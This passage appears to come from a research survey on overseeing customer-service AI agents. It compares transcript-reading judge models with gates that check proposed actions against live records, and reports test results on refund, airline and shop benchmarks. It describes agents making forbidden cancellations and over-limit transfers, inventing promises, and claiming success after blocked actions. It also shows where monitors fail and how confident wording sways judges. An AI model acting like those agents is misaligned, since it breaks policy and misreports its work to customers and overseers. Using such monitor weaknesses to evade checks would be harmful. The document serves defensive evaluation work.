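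A gate must turn its score into a decision to allow or block a call. If it sees only the call, it must decide the same way each time, so it errs at least once when the same call is right after one history and wrong after another. Two runs of the same task in Rupawalla's simulated bank contain such a call. In one, Gemini 4 Argon read that a revised approval request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, though it was authorized to transfer only $43,650. In the other, it waited for the approval before transferring the same amount.

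### The same argument for missing records

The proof in *PolicyGuard* concerns a checker that lacks the conversation and the earlier tool results, but none of its three steps depends on which information is missing. Let T be everything a text-only monitor reads, including the full transcript, and let R be the records it cannot query. The same steps give an extra risk of E[Var(p(T,R) | T)].

Suppose a shop's agent makes 10,000 refund calls whose text differs only in order numbers, which carry no information about the return. The return has arrived in 8,000 cases. A monitor that could read the return status would make no errors, since p would be 1 or 0 for every call. Without the status, the best score is 0.8 for every call. The squared error is then (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 for each of the 8,000 correct refunds and 0.8² = 0.64 for each of the 2,000 wrong ones. The average is 0.16, which is also the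 variance, 0.8 × 0.2.

Used as a gate, this monitor either approves 2,000 wrong refunds or blocks 8,000 correct ones. Approving half the calls at random would let through about 1,000 wrong refunds and block about 4,000 correct ones. A larger model or a better prompt cannot do better, for the same reason that no judge could tell Mohammadi's runs apart when the replies were identical.

Missing facts cause false alarms in tests as well. In *LEANGUARD*, a judge that read only the dialogue flagged 18 tool calls that switched on roaming for a customer's phone line. The gate had allowed them because the simulator reported that the line was abroad.

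How much the missing record matters depends on how often the agent breaks the rule. If the return had arrived in 99% of cases, the risk would be 0.0099, and approving every refund would let through 100 wrong ones in 10,000. A shop might accept that error rate for small refunds, but it should not assume the rate will hold, because customers may learn that nobody checks.

### Where the argument does not apply

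The theorem does not show that an error was unavoidable if the monitor had the relevant fact. Before the premature $51,800 transfer, the agent had read that the request was pending, so a judge with the transcript could have caught the error. The theorem also does not guarantee that a monitor with every relevant fact will use them correctly.

A monitor can sometimes piece together a fact that the transcript never states in full. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) reconstructs a shopping cart by reapplying the successful tool results in order. This is reliable as long as every change goes through the agent's tools. If the customer also edits the cart on the website, the monitor cannot tell from the transcript what the cart contains.

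The numbers also improve when the text is correlated with the hidden record. Suppose that the customer gives a tracking number in half of the 10,000 calls, and that the return has arrived in 95% of those cases and 65% of the others. The overall rate is still 80%, but the risk falls from 0.16 to about 0.14. A gate that approves only the calls with a tracking number lets through 250 wrong refunds and blocks 3,250 correct ones. That may well be better than either of the original options, but it depends on how honest customers usually behave, and anyone who wants a refund without returning the goods can type a tracking number too.

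The largest gain comes from letting the monitor request evidence. The judge in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) reads a shortened record of a run and can either decide or request one hidden segment if the visible evidence is not enough. A refund monitor could have a similar third verdict, "look up the return status first". In the example, 10,000 lookups would remove every error, even though the monitor still reads only text. This requires a tool that returns the status, and the monitor has to read the tool's result rather than the agent's summary of it.

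Once the relevant records are available, the check may not need a language model. *GroundEval* (2026) considers whether an agent used a document that the person it was working for could not have seen at the time. A judge cannot verify this from the agent's log alone. It also needs the access policy, the event log and the document's timestamps in machine-readable form, which a program can then compare directly.

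## How well monitors that read transcripts have done in tests

Tests on simulated refund desks, airlines and shops show how often a judge passes a bad run even when the deciding fact is in its input. They also show that the most common score, the share of bad runs a judge flags, can make a useless judge look good.

### Flagging bad runs without detecting the fault

Mohammadi's refund desk has a scripted agent that always follows the shop's procedure. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the item's refund policy, checks eligibility, refunds or escalates, and replies. The test set contains 100 of these correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. Mohammadi planted each fault, so every label is exact and nobody had to annotate the runs.

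Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, served as two judges. The first read only the customer's request and the agent's reply. The second read every step and was told to check each one against the procedure.

The reply-only judge flagged 76% of the runs in which the agent refunded too much (its *recall* on this fault). But overpayment is one of the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, so the judge could not have detected it. It flagged those runs because it tended to flag refund replies in general, including correct ones.

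*Paired discrimination* removes this effect. Each faulty run has a *clean parent*, the correct run from which it came, and

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged.

A judge scores +1 if it flags every faulty run and no clean parent, and 0 if it flags both at the same rate, however high its recall.

| Fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge: recall | Paired | Step-checking judge: recall | Paired |
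|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds more than the authorized amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stops before acting | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

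The differences in the reply-only judge's recall come from the kind of request. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of the 50 correct runs in which the agent escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request. An agent can overpay only when a refund is due, so overpayment appears only among the requests this judge flags most often, even when the agent handles them correctly.

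Its recall was also unstable. In October, two months after the first test, the same model ran with the same prompt on a newer version of the serving software and flagged only 20% to 26% of the faults in the first four rows. Paired discrimination stayed at zero.

Recall alone is a bad basis for choosing a judge. When told to check every step, Llama 3.1 8B, an even smaller model, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was about zero.

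### What changes when the judge checks every step

The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. But 100 correct runs are too few to show that a judge is ready for live traffic, because its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If the rate were that high and 5% of live runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be right.

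The two judges differed in what they read and in what they had to look for. To separate the two, Mohammadi tested the other combinations:

- With the step-checking instructions but only the reply to read, paired discrimination on the four hidden faults was about zero.
- With every step to read but instructions to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason, it was +0.69.

The judge needs both the steps and an instruction to check them. In the second combination, it caught all 100 runs with an unchecked or excessive refund. It caught only 32 of the 50 lookups for an invented product and 6 of the 50 redundant order lookups, although its input contained the evidence for the ones it missed.

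Both judges had trouble detecting invented promises. In one run the agent followed the procedure and then added "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though no tool result mentioned a subscription. The step-checking judge found all six steps in order and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%, even though it had been instructed that a reply may assert only what the tool results support. It flagged an invented 10-euro voucher all 8 times, but flagged the other three invented sentences only once in 42 runs.

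Asking the judge three times and taking the majority verdict tripled the cost and did not help. The majority missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three answers flagged the run.

A separate check on the reply may work better. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a programmed rule that every identifier, file path and number in an agent's answer must appear in an earlier tool result, and tests it on questions about code. On the refund desk, the rule could catch the 10-euro voucher, but it would let through the sentence about the cancelled subscription, which contains no identifier or number.

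The faults in these tests were planted, whereas a real agent makes different mistakes and describes them in its own words. Mohammadi therefore let Qwen2.5-14B run the refund desk for 60 episodes. A rule-based checker flagged 13, all because the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same session. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution.

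The reply-only judge did better on these 13, flagging 11, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 episodes that the checker had passed. The step-checking judge flagged 4 of those. The sample is small, and the same model was both agent and judge. Still, the perfect scores in the table come from single edits of otherwise correct runs, so a builder should not expect them on live traffic.

### Picking out false successes

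Advani also measured how well judges could pick out the false successes among the τ²-bench runs, using *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose a judge gives two false successes scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and two genuine successes scores of 0.5 and 0.2. If each false success is paired with each genuine one, the false success has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means the judge tends to score genuine successes higher than false ones. AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are.

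The test set contained about 300 runs, split roughly evenly among false successes, genuine successes and failures the agent had admitted. Five judges each got five versions of the prompt. One contained the full transcript, and another left out the agent's closing message. The others added a checklist, removed everything the agent had written, or asked for a turn-by-turn review. In a further test, three of the judges received the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions.

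| Judge | Full transcript | Closing message removed | Best of the five prompts | Full transcript plus task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | – |

These scores measure how well the judges told false successes from genuine ones, and none is above 0.65. Giving the judge the task specification raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.63 and did not improve Llama's, even though it should have made the job easy by letting the judge compare the expected actions with the actual calls.

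The prompt may account for part of the low scores, because it asked whether the agent had completed the user's task and did not include the company's policy. When an airline agent correctly refuses a cancellation, a sensible judge could answer no, but the benchmark counts the run as a success. Giving the judge the task specification removes that ambiguity, but the scores were still poor.

All five judges are old by the standards of late 2026, so these numbers say little about what a current model would score.

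### Word-frequency classifiers

Advani also trained classifiers that count the words and word pairs in a run, without using a language model. They give more weight to terms that are rare in other runs and learn which ones are associated with false success. Two such classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85 on tasks absent from the training data. Each verdict took about a millisecond, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

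The classifiers did not transfer well between domains. They scored 0.67 to 0.70 on average when trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. The simpler classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83 when given 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. A company would therefore need to find and label dozens of its own false successes before the classifier was much use.

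The labels also favor classifiers that count words, because the false-success label depends on the wording of the closing message, while genuine successes did not have to pass such a filter. Removing the 30 strongest words and phrases left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.94, but the classifier in that test had already seen other runs of the same tasks. AppWorld provides better evidence because its labels do not depend on wording. A classifier that read only the sequence of software calls reached 0.95 there.

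With a budget to review 10% of runs, the τ²-bench classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were right. The comparison is unfair to the judge because, going by the published precision and recall, false successes made up about 45% of its test runs but only about 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect monitor finds at most 22% of the false successes if they make up 45% of runs and it can flag only 10%. The classifier is still clearly better by AUROC, but the gap is much smaller than the difference in recall suggests.

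This kind of classifier does not check whether a refund exists. It can help decide which runs a person should read first, but half its flags at that setting are false alarms, which is too many to let it block or reverse actions automatically.

### Forbidden writes that judges passed

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested judges on forbidden writes. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each ran 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench three times under each of four conditions, one without gates and three with them, for a total of 2,160 episodes. GPT-4.1 mini then judged every episode twice from its transcript.

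The judge gave the same verdict on both calls in 98.2% of episodes, but agreed with final-state scoring in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that final-state scoring failed, and failed only 17 that final-state scoring passed. Consistency across repeated calls therefore does not show that a judge is right.

Final-state scoring has faults of its own, so two people also labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any automatic verdict. They assessed whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and been right to make or withhold a write. They confirmed 11 forbidden writes. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy did not allow it to. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the episode.

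In the main experiment, the judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document. Im then gave three models the full transcripts of the 120 episodes. The last column below applies the idea of paired discrimination to the published counts, although these good and bad episodes are not matched pairs.

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong write decisions flagged (of 53) | Fully correct episodes flagged (of 55) | Difference in flag rates |
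|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 | 10 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 | 13 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 | 19 points |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 | 13 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 | 44 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 | 23 points |
| One-bit check | 0 | 24 | 2 | 42 points |
| Final-state scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 | 59 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol was a much better judge than either GPT-4.1 model. Adding the policy made it catch all 11 forbidden writes, but it also wrongly flagged 40 of the 55 correct episodes. A judge that flagged forbidden writes at that same rate would have caught about 8 of them. So most of the apparent gain from the policy could come from flagging more episodes overall.

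Some of those 40 flags may have been reasonable. When the annotators first judged policy compliance, they agreed on only 65% of episodes. They then adopted a rule that an episode complies if its final state does, even if the agent made missteps and corrected them along the way. A judge with the policy in its prompt may still count those missteps as violations. No evaluator in the main experiment matched the final policy compliance labels more often than marking every episode "compliant" would have.

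The other weakness is the small number of cases. With 11 forbidden writes, a judge that passes 6 could have a true miss rate from about 23% to 83%. The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable when measured on all 53 wrong write decisions. The two annotators were Im and a colleague, though both worked without seeing the evaluators' verdicts.

### The one-bit check

The *one-bit check* in the table uses no language model. It compares whether the task called for a write with whether the agent made one, and fails the episode if the two differ.

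The check caught all 11 forbidden writes, but Im's definition guaranteed that result. An episode counted as a forbidden write only if the annotators called the write decision wrong and the agent had written where the answer key expected no write. The second condition is the check itself. The check's 2 false alarms in 55 correct episodes are more informative.

The check does not detect writes with the wrong content. It missed 29 of the 53 episodes with a wrong write decision. In 25 of those 29, the task called for a write and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. For example, the check would pass the airline agent that refunded $200 when the rule set the amount at $100.

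It also needs an answer key for every task. Im suggests that a company could specify for each type of request whether a write should occur. That works for questions about opening hours, which should never lead to a write, but not for refund requests, where the right answer depends on the records. To know that order 4821 should not be refunded, someone would have to look up its return status, which is the check the shop wanted the monitor to do.

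Im also used the one-bit check to estimate how common forbidden writes are. Without gates, 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%) contained a write although the task called for none. The rate was 19.3% for airline tasks and 0.8% for retail tasks, few of which require a refusal. These rates come from two older agents and exclude forbidden writes in tasks that called for some other write.

### Missing evidence and unused evidence

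Judges did worse in some tests than in others, partly because they failed for different reasons. In the refund desk test, the judge that saw only the replies had no evidence of four of the six faults. In other tests, the judge had evidence that was incomplete or cut short, or had all the evidence and did not use it.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models, the newest of them GPT-5.4. The judges scored planned tool calls from only the request and the tool descriptions. On deliberately vague requests, their agreement with a program's scores was between 77% and 82%, regardless of model size. Asking for written reasoning added at most 0.3 percentage points. Showing GPT-5.4 the correct calls lowered its average agreement by 1.5 points. The program compares argument names but not their values, so this test cannot show whether a judge would notice a refund of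 the wrong amount.

Builders can easily overlook that a transcript has been shortened, because they see the full text and the judge does not. In Im's main experiment, the judge received at most 600 characters of each tool result and 12,000 characters of the whole transcript. Of the 120 labelled episodes, 57 exceeded the transcript limit. Restoring the full text made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 mini's results, so truncation was not the main problem there. In Im's test of gates, however, an 800-character limit cut off an order status that began at character 950, so the gate's model rejected a valid change. Builders can check for this by searching the exact text the judge receives for the field that the decision depends on.

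Even with the full transcript and the policy, GPT-4.1 approved 10 of the 11 forbidden writes. The annotators recognised all 11 from the same two documents, which makes this the clearest case of a judge failing despite having enough evidence.

Judges may also make errors because they treat confident wording as proof. Advani took runs in which the agent had admitted failure and had a language model rewrite the closing messages to claim success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. Removing the closing message improved four of the five judges, but most of them only slightly, and the best AUROC was still 0.64. So wording explains some of the errors, but probably not most.

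In a larger test on programming agents, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) randomly varied whether judges saw the agent's final message along with its code changes. Seeing the message did not measurably increase the share of wrong changes that three judges accepted. This is compatible with the customer service result, because a code change gives a judge something to inspect besides the message, while in customer service the closing message may be the only place where the outcome is stated plainly.

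### Tests of newer judges

Few tests so far have used models from the second half of 2026, but those few suggest the newest judges are often too strict, while older ones were too lenient.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes a test in which judges had to name the step where a run went wrong or answer "no mistake". The test used 60 failed and 10 successful runs from an agent built on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B.

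| Judge | Failed runs flagged (of 60) | Successful runs flagged (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 3 |
| o3 | 45 | 3 |

The two GPT-6 models have the highest recall of the judges here, but they also flagged every successful run, so they rank last by the difference between the columns. There were only ten successful runs, and some may contain a real mistake from which the agent recovered. A prompt that asks for the faulty step may also push a judge towards finding one.

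Li had GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini judge conversations in which two older agents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, handled 155 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The judges had the policy and the full conversation, including tool results. Each judge's errors differed between the two agents. One preferred the agent that the benchmark had scored nine points lower, because the judge penalized a procedural habit that the benchmark ignores.

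That result resembles GPT-5.6 Sol's 40 disputed flags. A strict judge's flags may be mistakes, or they may identify procedural violations like those Cao and colleagues found in successful runs. The false-alarm count does not distinguish the two, so someone has to read a sample of the flags and decide whether the company cares about what they describe.

New judges can still be too lenient when they lack evidence. Li also had them assess code changes by 35 programming agents without running the tests. GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the wrong changes by the median agent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted about 66%. On the same problems, the judges accepted wrong changes from the stronger half of the agents at a rate 21 to 26 percentage points higher than from the weaker half.

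Li used judges' error rates on an older version of an agent to correct the scores of the next version. The correction raised the average error in the comparison between the two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Replacing an agent therefore requires labelling a sample of the new agent's runs and measuring the judge's error rates again.

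## Checking a proposed action against live records

For order 4821, a gate needs one database query and one comparison. A full policy contains dozens of rules, many with exceptions. A builder has to find the rules, turn them into code, and check that the code matches what the company meant.

### Building the gate

The work has six steps:

1. List the tools that change records.
2. For each tool, collect every sentence in the policy that limits its use.
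3. Keep the rules that a program can decide from the call's arguments and current records.
4. Write each rule as a function that takes the tool name, the arguments and the records, and returns "allow" or "reject".
5. Send every write through these functions before the tool runs.
6. If a function rejects the call, return the reason to the agent in place of the tool's result.

A rule missed in step 2 never becomes code. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) had language models match passages of the simulated airline's policy to the tools they govern. GPT-4o found 77% of the relevant passages, and it did worse when the researchers padded the document with policies that did not apply. A person should therefore check the document afterwards for sentences that no rule covers.

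According to *PolicyGuard*, 29 of the airline's 43 requirements can't be checked from the call's arguments alone. In step 3, a builder can keep the ones that need only a database lookup, but has to leave out the ones that depend on the conversation. The company can make some of these checkable by recording the relevant information in the database, for example by having the customer press a confirmation button that creates a record.

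In step 5, the gate must cover every route to the records. If a tool's own code can call the payment service directly, a gate that sits only between the agent and its tools will miss that call.

The builder also has to choose what happens when the gate fails, for example because a field is missing. Reddy and colleagues let the call through, so that a bug in a gate could not block correct work. *LEANGUARD* blocks the call, so that missing evidence never counts as permission. Blocking is usually safer for refunds, because the shop can pay a blocked refund later but may not be able to recover one it has paid.

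### A cancellation rule on two bookings

The simulated airline lets a customer cancel a trip if at least one of four conditions holds. The customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled a flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has travel insurance and a covered reason such as illness. Once the customer has flown any part of the trip, none of these applies. In pseudocode:

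```
function check_cancellation(tool, args, db, now):
    if tool is not "cancel_reservation":
        return ALLOW

    r = db.find_reservation(args.reservation_id)

    if r does not exist:
        return REJECT("There is no such reservation.")
    if the customer has flown any flight in r:
        return REJECT("The customer has already flown part of this trip.")

    if now - r.booked_at <= 24 hours:      return ALLOW
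    if the airline cancelled a flight in r: return ALLOW
    if r.cabin is "business":              return ALLOW

    if r.has_insurance:
        return REFER("Insured. Check the reason for cancelling.")

    return REJECT("Booked over 24 hours ago, not business class, no
                   insurance, and the airline cancelled no flight.")
```

The forbidden booking, SI5UKW, comes from *LedgerAgent*. It is an uninsured basic economy ticket, booked more than 24 hours ago, and the airline has not cancelled a flight. The allowed booking, K7QX2M, is invented. It is also an uninsured basic economy ticket, but the customer booked it three hours ago. We assume neither customer has flown yet.

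| Check | K7QX2M | SI5UKW |
|---|---|---|
| Has the customer flown any part? | No | No |
| Booked within 24 hours? | Yes, so allow | No |
| Did the airline cancel a flight? | Not reached | No |
| Business class? | Not reached | No |
| Insured? | Not reached | No |
| Verdict | Allow | Reject |

The order of the checks matters. If the 24-hour check came first, a customer could book in the morning, fly at noon and cancel in the evening.

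In the insured case, the rule depends only partly on records. The database shows that the customer has insurance but not why they are cancelling, so the function passes the call to a person or to a checker that reads the conversation. If the customer is uninsured, the function can reject the call without knowing the reason. A complete gate would need further functions, such as one to check that the reservation belongs to the customer in the conversation.

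The function reads the booking time from the database, so a customer cannot change the verdict by lying about when they booked. One airline task tests this with a customer who gives a false booking time. Across several setups with two older models, Reddy and colleagues found that gated agents solved the task in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without gates solved it at most once in 16.

The text of the rejection also affects what the agent does next. *LEANGUARD* compared a bare denial with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint. Agents repeated the same forbidden call 30% of the time after a bare denial and 22% after an explained one. With the explanation, they also met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of cases, up from 5.5%. Most denied actions could not be recovered this way, often because the policy did not allow them at all.

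When a gate blocks an action, the agent has to be notified before it replies to the customer, or it can report a success that didn't happen. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a gate blocked actions but notified the agent only on the next turn. For one small model, 70 of 86 blocked actions came with a reply that read as if the action had been completed. Notifying the agent in the same turn eliminated these replies.

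### Four hand-written gates on the airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues tested gates of this kind on all 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, with five runs per task. Their agent, gpt-4o-mini, is a small and now old model. Without gates, 78% of its failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error.

The four gates are short Python functions, and none of them calls a language model. One applies the cancellation rule, one checks bag prices and allowances, and one blocks any change to the number of passengers. The fourth blocks a write to any record that the agent has not read during the session, so it needs a log of the session as well as the database.

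| Agent | Runs per task | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 5 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 points | 4.0 to 21.2 |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated | 15 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 points | 4.1 to 21.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 points | 0.4 to 20.8 |

The repeat used new random seeds and gave almost the same result. The GPT-5.2 result has no repeat, and its interval nearly reaches zero. The small agent also became more consistent, with the chance that all five runs of a task succeed rising from 8% to 26%.

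If the gates caused the gain, it should appear mainly on the tasks where they blocked something. Reddy and colleagues express this as

overall gain ≈ share of tasks where a gate blocks a call × gain on those tasks.

For gpt-4o-mini, the gates blocked a call on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Because those tasks make up 52% of the total, their 19.2-point gain accounts for about 10 of the 12.4 points gained overall. On the other 24 tasks, success rose by 5 points, which could be chance. For GPT-5.2, success rose from 33% to 67% on the 18 tasks where a gate blocked a call and fell slightly on the rest.

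On tasks where the gates blocked an action, the small agent still failed two thirds of its runs. A gate can stop a forbidden cancellation, but the agent must then work out what it may do instead. On one task, gpt-4o-mini kept trying actions that the gate blocked, and it failed all five runs.

Reddy and colleagues then compared each blocked call with the answer key. They counted a block as correct if the key's actions did not include that write. The audit includes a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, that they did not use in the main test. The last column gives the change in success, in percentage points, when they removed each row's gate from the set of five.

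| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Precision | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rule | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Bag allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The bag gate was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. It always gave the same verdict for the same inputs, as code does, but it applied a bad version of the rule. A builder who looked only at the 12-point gain would have deployed it.

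Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the gain. The gate's precision supports this, but the last column supports it only weakly, since removing the gate reduced the 12-point gain by 2 points. All the changes in that column are smaller than the uncertainty in the main comparison, about 9 points either way, so they don't show that the cancellation gate produced the whole gain or that the other gates did harm.

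The 161 correct blocks come from at most 50 tasks, so many repeat the same situation. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the benchmark's tasks, but held out none. They did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much. Part of the gain may also come from the information in the rejection message.

### Where blocking adds little or does harm

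A gate adds little if the tool already enforces the rule. On eight tasks from the simulated shop, whose tools check order status themselves, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues traced most of the drop to a bug in their retail gate, which blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On BFCL, a general test of tool use, their gate never blocked a call in 200 tasks. If a company can change the tool, it may be simpler to put the rule in the tool.

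A company could also show the agent the relevant records, or tell it what they imply, without blocking anything. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* compares these options in a simulated purchasing project. A user asks the agent to carry out steps over 44 turns, sometimes mentioning a finished step again or asking for one that is not yet possible. An episode succeeds only if the agent carries out every permitted step exactly once and no others. Here are the results for projects with ten steps:

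| What the agent gets | 235B model | 235B model with reasoning | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| An accurate checklist each turn | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that blocks violations | 98% | 95% | 98% |

(235B and 35B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.) Accurate information was often not enough. In one episode, the larger model noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated it. Reasoning before each turn made the differences much smaller, so a gate may matter less for a model that reasons well.

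On τ²-bench's airline tasks, the gate raised the 235B model's success rate from 39% to 54%, with a 95% interval of 4 to 26 points for the gain. Showing the agent the same information raised it to 52%, and a notice that the agent could override raised it to 49%. So the gate added little to task success beyond the effect of the information. Its clearer advantage is that no write that broke its rules went through.

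The share of episodes with a wrong write fell from 54% to 35%. The remaining wrong writes were ones that the rules allow but the task did not call for, or ones with the wrong content.

The gate changed nothing for the 35B model because only 3.5% of its episodes contained a violation that the gate could catch. The rate varies widely between agents. Reddy and colleagues' gates blocked at least one call in 33% of gpt-4o-mini's runs and 17% of GPT-5.2's, though some of those blocks were mistakes. A builder can measure this in advance by running the gate without blocking anything and counting the calls it would have rejected.

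Enforcement lowered the score on PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from free text when to act. No database field shows this, so the gate relied on a language model's judgement. The 35B model scored 63% with only the transcript and 72% when it could also see the record of its tasks. With the gate, its score fell to 55%. In an average run, the gate refused about 22 actions, and 17 of those actions were correct.

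Wrong records cause the same problem. Success fell from 98% to 72% when the purchasing gate's records contained an average of 0.8 planted errors per episode, and to 41% with 1.9. An agent that only sees a wrong record may still notice the mistake, but an agent behind a gate cannot act on what it notices. The record can also change between the check and the write.

### Generating the checks from the policy text

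Writing every rule by hand takes time, and someone has to update the code whenever the policy changes. ToolGuard, the system that Zwerdling and colleagues built at IBM, has a language model write the code before the agent goes into service. It works in four stages:

1. A model splits the policy into small rules and assigns each one to the tools it limits.
2. For each rule, it writes examples of requests that comply and requests that do not. An expert can review and edit the rules and examples.
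3. The examples become software tests, with made-up database responses where a rule needs a lookup.
4. A model writes one function per rule and revises it until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.

When the agent proposes a write, the code receives the arguments, the conversation so far and access to the lookup tools. If any function fails, the agent gets an explanation and must revise its plan.

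The researchers also wrote 61 tests by hand, which the model generating the code did not see. GPT-4.1's code passed 82% of them on average when people had assigned the rules to the tools, and 75% when GPT-4o had assigned them. The pass rate for the worst tool was 54%. Tests with permitted requests failed more often than tests with forbidden ones, because some functions contained invented code that crashed.

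ToolGuard raised success from 45.0% to 68.5% on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Repeating the policy to the agent before every action helped only slightly. Because the agent should refuse in most of these tasks, they are a poor measure of how often ToolGuard blocks permitted requests. The failed tests suggest that it sometimes does.

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) turns the policy into logical constraints instead. When the agent proposes a write, a language model extracts the relevant values, such as the booking time and the cabin, from the conversation and the call's arguments. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then receives the policy, these values, and the statement that the policy permits the call. If they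 contradict each other, the gate blocks the call and reports which statements conflict.

This design has two weak points. A language model supplies the values, so the solver can reason correctly from a wrong booking time. The solver also looks for any consistent case, so it can fill in a missing value with one that makes the call permissible.

With GPT-4.1 as the agent, about half of the writes on the airline tasks were invalid without the solver, compared with 29% when the agent used it. The agent also made fewer correct writes with the solver, and overall success was about the same or slightly better.

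### Proving that the gate follows its rules

*LEANGUARD* uses Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Its policies for τ²-bench's airline, shop and telecom company contain 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines. Before each call, the gate takes a snapshot of the records and combines it with a log of earlier events, so a rule can require that the agent has already read this particular order. It allows a call only if

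- at least one rule permits this kind of call,
- every requirement that applies is met,
- no prohibition applies, and
- none of these checks ends in an error.

Each rule's meaning is defined separately in formal logic. A proof then shows that, for every possible history, the program allows a call only if the call satisfies that definition. Lean checks the proof once, when the policy is built, so it adds no delay during a conversation. The guarantee holds if the snapshot is accurate and every write passes through the gate.

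Five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each ran 278 tasks. Without the gate, they made at least 33 writes that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. With the gate they made none, which follows from the design because the same rules block calls and define violations. Task success was 72.7% without the gate, 70.9% with it when denials included a reason, and 68.9% when they didn't. The difference between the first two rates could be chance.

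*LEANGUARD* can also search for a small correction to a rejected call and prove that the policy would allow it. Of 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, it found a correction for 88, usually within milliseconds. In 64 of these, the correction was to send the refund to the original payment method. *LEANGUARD* ran this search on recorded episodes, so no agent has yet received such a suggestion.

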